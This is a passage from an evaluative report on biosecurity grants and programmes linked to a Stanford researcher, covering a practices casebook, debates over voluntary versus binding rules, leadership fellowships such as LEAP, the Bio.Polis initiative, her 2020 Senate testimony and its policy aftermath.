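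NTI also said the project had created a network of organisations committed to sharing and testing safety strategies, but gave no membership figures or later results. Bio.Polis quoted praise from three outside experts, all of whom the researchers had interviewed or consulted for the Casebook. The best evidence is for a more modest benefit to participants, who said that describing their practices to an outsider helped them understand what they were doing. Several put those practices in writing for the first time.

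### Voluntary learning and binding rules

The participants were unusually willing and well connected. The researchers had looked for organisations that already managed biorisk, and a third of those they approached never replied. At least five of the eight case studies involved a contributor who had written with Palmer or Evans. Eleven of the 20 participating organisations were American, and all eight case studies describe American or European organisations. The study did not include industry, although the 2020 article had called for a review that covered companies and regions with little biosecurity governance.

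Greene and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that their existing networks affected the sample and that COVID-19 made some organisations more reluctant to take part. They also found it exceptionally difficult to determine whether a practice works, because circumstances differ and there are no established measures, so they relied on expert opinion and on what organisations said about themselves. One interviewee reported a dramatic fall in laboratory accidents after stronger procedures were introduced, but the Casebook gives no figures or comparison. Reviewers almost never rejected a proposal outright, preferring to help researchers make it safer. That could mean cooperation works well, or that reviewers find it hard to reject proposals.

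The researchers reply that the Casebook is a starting point, and that practices must be visible before anyone can evaluate them. That is a fair defence of publishing the case studies, but it doesn't justify copying the practices. It also doesn't settle what to do about organisations that would never volunteer for such a study.

Binding rules would reach those organisations. Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues point out in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (2020) that institutions have to pay for biosecurity themselves, often to meet vague demands, so they have reason to spend as little as possible. The benefits go largely to other people. NIH enforces its genetic engineering rules through funding, but much synthetic biology is now done without NIH money. The United States has a commission that oversees university research reactors, but no equivalent for biosecurity. Fukuyama's point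 about NIH strengthens the case for an independent regulator, which would not have to promote the research it was restricting.

The Casebook contains evidence for this view too. The MIT-Broad Foundry created its formal process because a US defence research agency required one as a condition of funding. Denmark's biosecurity office enforces a national law. *Science* revised its risk assessment after the controversy over an H5N1 paper, and another organisation restructured its system after laboratory infections led to audits. Requirements or crises prompted these changes, though learning from other organisations may have improved the practices later.

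There is also a case for beginning with persuasion. In *The challenge of framing for efforts to mitigate the risks*, Husbands (2018) argues that scientists respond better to an emphasis on responsibilities than on requirements, especially at first. Rules can also go out of date, and the US dual-use policies show that a government can make a narrow list compulsory. Trump and colleagues themselves want government oversight to work alongside voluntary efforts, such as DNA synthesis companies' screening of orders.

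Palmer and Evans do not oppose regulation. According to Stanford CISAC's *Strengthen Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, Palmer, Relman and other researchers recommended a reset of US and global policy. In a 2026 talk reported in CSPO's *Advisor*, Evans supported a Senate bill on DNA synthesis screening, though he thought it covered only a tiny part of the problem. He described American biotechnology governance as "fragmented, reactive and outdated", much as Relman had in 2015.

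A law could require every laboratory to assess its risks while leaving room to test different methods. Canada already requires all institutions that work with pathogens or toxins to assess the dual-use risks of their research, whoever pays for it. A similar law elsewhere could also require laboratories to report near misses, which would give researchers evidence from laboratories that would never volunteer for a case study. It would need to protect people who reported honestly, because fear of liability already keeps some organisations from writing down their procedures and would also discourage them from reporting mistakes.

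## Leadership training and policy engagement

Palmer also trained people who might later run laboratories, companies and government offices, and she advised the US government. Open Philanthropy paid for some training of this kind, but most of Palmer's own programmes had other known funders.

### LEAP

Palmer and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy started the Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program (LEAP) in 2012, four years before the first Open Philanthropy grant. They wanted to prepare people early in their careers to steer synthetic biology in the public interest. LEAP's *2012 Annual Report* lists five supporters: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Synberc, the Woodrow Wilson Center and the BioBricks Foundation, a non-profit that runs synthetic biology conferences.

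The first programme was a five-day workshop near Washington in October 2012. Its 20 fellows ranged from senior graduate students to new heads of research groups and came from universities, companies, national laboratories, government, think tanks and community laboratories. They worked with experienced mentors to write "strategic action plans", each describing a problem in the field and steps towards solving it, and pitched them to a panel of experts. One group proposed a new way to fund research on environmental risks. Others worked on undergraduate courses, standards for measuring the safety of biological products, and an international society for synthetic biology.

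By 2015 LEAP had become a year-long fellowship that people could do alongside their jobs. Synbio LEAP's *Synthetic Biology Leadership Excellence Accelerator Program 2015* (2015) profiles 23 fellows. The programme began with a February meeting in Washington on the politics and economics of synthetic biology. In June the fellows were to spend a week developing their plans at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Mentors advised them during the year, and the best plans won "catalyst grants" as initial funding. SynBioBeta's *The Newest Synbio LEAP Fellows* names Synberc among that year's sponsors. A Sloan Foundation programme director sat on LEAP's advisory board.

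Synbio LEAP's *LEAP in Review*, which covers the first five years, describes much the same design. Applicants nominated themselves and competed for places. The first retreat introduced them to the people and organisations with a stake in biotechnology, and the second taught them how to lead projects when those groups wanted different things.

It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The 2015 booklet says the first fellows' plans helped start education initiatives, research programmes and policy work, but does not link any particular plan to a result. It also quotes enthusiastic participants, one of whom felt that their career had taken "a major shift in a positive direction", but the programme produced the booklet itself and would naturally have quoted its happiest participants.

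Fellows' later careers are better evidence, though LEAP chose people who were already doing well. Ryan Morhard, a lawyer in the first group, went on to lead international partnerships at the US health department and then the World Economic Forum's work on biological risks, according to CNAS's *Ryan Morhard*. That is the sort of career LEAP aimed to produce, but he was already working at a biosecurity centre when he joined. When Kevin Esvelt became a fellow in 2015, he had already described how gene drives might alter wild populations and called for public discussion before anyone used them. LEAP may have helped both men with contacts and confidence, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

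LEAP also covered much more than biosecurity. About half of the 2015 fellows had founded or ran companies, in fields from vaccines to colour-changing flowers, and only one appears to have worked for a biosecurity organisation. That breadth could be useful, since company founders make many of the decisions that Palmer wanted people to make more carefully, but it makes LEAP an indirect way to reduce the risk of a deliberate attack.

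A year of workshops also could not give anyone a stable job. Palmer's slides for a National Academies forum, *Enabling Next Generation Synthetic Biology Leadership* (2013), quote a young researcher who thought the biggest problem was the lack of "long-term, stable" funding. Four years later, Zabel described a similar problem in biosecurity.

### Training that Open Philanthropy funded by name

Open Philanthropy is not known to have sponsored LEAP, and neither of its announcements of Palmer's grants mentions leadership training. Her first grant could have covered some of her time on the programme, though, because its stated purpose was broad and LEAP was still running when the grant began.

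Open Philanthropy openly funded two other programmes. In April 2017 it gave the BioBricks Foundation, founded by Endy, $152,950 for biosecurity activities at SB7.0, a synthetic biology conference in Singapore that June. The grant funded a panel discussion and the SB7.0 Biosecurity Fellowship, which the foundation ran with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy counted 30 fellows from 20 countries, all early-career scientists or policymakers. The grant came to at most about $5,100 per fellow.

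The following year it gave $127,600 to the Johns Hopkins centre and $42,000 to SynBioBeta for a similar fellowship and panel at SynBioBeta's 2018 industry conference.

Both programmes taught biosecurity to people who were already at a synthetic biology meeting or wanted to be. That fits Open Philanthropy's concerns more closely than LEAP's general leadership training. However, Open Philanthropy's account of the SB7.0 fellowship gives only the attendance, so it is no easier to tell whether those fellows did anything differently afterwards.

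### From CISAC to Bio.Polis

Palmer's research group grew into a larger Stanford programme, the Bio Policy and Leadership in Society Initiative (Bio.Polis). She still listed CISAC as her employer in March 2020, so she probably moved to her new post in the bioengineering department later that year. Bio.Polis was an initiative of that department in partnership with CISAC, with support from Stanford's university-wide Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub. In iGEM's interview *the equality pursuit*, Palmer said that bioengineering and CISAC's parent institute jointly supported Bio.Polis.

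Bio.Polis wanted scientists to think about policy while they were still designing a technology. Security was one of its five themes, alongside the bioeconomy (the part of the economy that uses biology to make things), public participation, strategy and possible futures. Its steering committee included Endy and Relman, Palmer's co-author on the 2015 article about biological risk. Bio.Polis' *People* lists a staff of two, including Palmer.

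Palmer directed the Bio Policy & Practices Lab, where the research took place. According to Bio.Polis' *Bio Policy & Practices Lab*, the group asked what leads researchers to consider the social effects of their work and what predicts success in team science. Those questions closely match Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant description and the iGEM team study. Open Philanthropy had supported her team's work on that study, so the lab is the part of Bio.Polis most likely to have used Open Philanthropy's money.

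Training researchers may have been one of the more lasting effects of Palmer's grants, but neither Stanford nor Open Philanthropy is known to have published a record of where her postdoctoral researchers went next. Greene, the Casebook's first author, was still publishing with Palmer on dual-use reviews in 2025, though one continuing collaboration is too little evidence to judge the training by.

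Bio.Polis ran the Bio Futures Fellowship for Stanford graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in any field. Fellows met every two weeks for three academic quarters, talked with people from government and industry, and developed their own projects. They also designed courses, workshops and later versions of the fellowship. Eligible fellows received $3,000. Stanford's *Bio Futures Fellowship* names the Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub as the source of support, so the programme cannot clearly be credited to Open Philanthropy.

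### The 2020 Senate testimony

Palmer gave her most detailed public advice to the US government on 3 March 2020, when she testified to a Senate subcommittee about the bioeconomy. She appeared as a CISAC researcher, about a year into the second Open Philanthropy grant. That grant may have paid for her time, but there is no public record that it did.

Palmer (2020), in *Securing U.S. Leadership in the Bioeconomy*, made five proposals:

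1. Set up a programme on the scale of a national laboratory to improve the measurement of living systems, so that the United States could write the standards that biotechnology companies use.
2. Create a centre for policy research alongside the scientists developing the technology, so that concerns about governance could influence its design.
3. Give a permanent government staff the job of coordinating biotechnology strategy across agencies, as the National Nanotechnology Initiative does for nanotechnology.
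4. Fund biotechnology research that treats social, economic and security questions as central topics, partly through large centres with plans for what happens when their money runs out.
5. Expand training from primary school to graduate school, including one- and two-year courses for industry jobs.

Palmer drew on her own experience for the last two, and disclosed that she had helped to run both Synberc and iGEM. At Synberc, research and education on policy had accounted for about a quarter of the centre's federal funding by the time that funding ended. She called iGEM the world's leading training programme in synthetic biology and wanted the government to support several teams in every congressional district.

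In her testimony, she argued mostly for keeping the United States ahead in biotechnology. She worried that talented people would go elsewhere and that other governments would use genetic data to track minorities. Her main biosecurity concern was that other countries might misread American research and reconsider biological weapons. The testimony only partly served Open Philanthropy's stated aim of reducing misuse.

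### What later policy took up

The third proposal, on coordination, got the furthest. In September 2022 President Biden signed an executive order on biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and the White House announced $2 billion for research, development and infrastructure. Interviewed for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *At White House Summit on Bioeconomy, Work of Stanford Scholars Takes Major*, Palmer and Endy welcomed the plan to coordinate work across government. President Trump revoked the order in March 2025.

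The following month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up to review the technology's importance for defence, published its own plan, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025). The plan's first recommendation was to establish a National Biotechnology Coordination Office. Five years after Palmer's testimony, the government still did not have the permanent office she had described.

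The other proposals made less visible progress:

- **Measurement.** The 2022 order sought changes to the codes that economists use to classify industries, so that they could count the bioeconomy properly. That is useful, but much smaller than a national laboratory. In the same interview, Palmer and Endy were still hoping that the government's standards agency would start developing common units and reference materials for biology.
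- **A policy centre.** Bio.Polis was close to what Palmer had described, but it was a Stanford initiative with support from Stanford units. No federal equivalent is known.
- **Research on social and security questions.** The $2 billion total does not show how much, if any, went to this work.
- **Training.** The government is not known to have adopted her plan for iGEM teams in every district.

There is little reason to think Palmer's testimony caused the changes that did happen. As she told the senators, the House had already passed a bill in December 2019 that included coordination between agencies. The COVID-19 pandemic and competition with China also gave politicians strong reasons to act.

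The commission's recommendation is not independent support for her idea either. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that Jason Kelly, the chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, would be the commission's first chair. Palmer joined Ginkgo at about that time and became the chair's representative on the commission's staff, starting in July 2023 according to The Org, a website that lists company staff. She may well have influenced the recommendation, but if so, she did it while on the commission's staff, after the second grant's three years had ended.

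In October 2019, Palmer and Endy also helped run sessions at a White House summit on the bioeconomy. The Stanford interview presents that summit as groundwork for the 2022 order, though the university has an interest in saying so about its own staff. Palmer also co-chaired the World Economic Forum's council on synthetic biology and helped develop Bio.Stories, a project with the Forum that collected stories about people's changing relationship with biology. These activities gave her access to decision-makers, but there is no evidence that they changed a particular policy.

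### The end of Bio.Polis and Palmer's later posts

Palmer started at Ginkgo Bioworks in February 2023, according to The Org. By June, she and Morhard, the former LEAP fellow, who had also joined the company, had signed the foreword to part of its *2022 sustainability report* (2023). According to her World Economic Forum biography, her job was to turn Ginkgo's promise to care how people used its technology into an operational strategy. Ginkgo had a commercial interest in how the government regulated biotechnology.

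Bio.Polis was still active in September 2022 but later closed. Its website describes it as "an experiment" that no longer runs research or programmes, and gives no date or reason for the closure. Palmer's departure is the most likely explanation, since she led the initiative, directed its lab and mentored its student fellows. In her testimony she had warned that the country would lose people and companies if research centres closed without transition plans. Part of the work survived at Stanford, where CISAC continued to offer a Biotechnology Innovation and International Security Fellowship, whose scholars study some of the same questions. The fellowship's funder is not known.

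Palmer's online biographies differ on what she did next. CISAC lists both the Ginkgo job and the Bio.Polis directorship as current, although Bio.Polis has closed. SynBioBeta's programme for May 2025 still listed her at Ginkgo, while the World Economic Forum lists that job as a former one and calls her an adviser on responsible innovation and security. The Forum also describes her as the commission chair's staff representative, but Kelly is no longer chair, and NSCEB now lists Senator Todd Young in that post.

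The most recent listing, in the Hoover Institution's *Bio Leadership Summit* (2026), gives her role as lead for responsible innovation at ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. No other source confirms the appointment, but the biographies that contradict it are older, so she probably left Ginkgo to work for the federal government between May 2025 and spring 2026.
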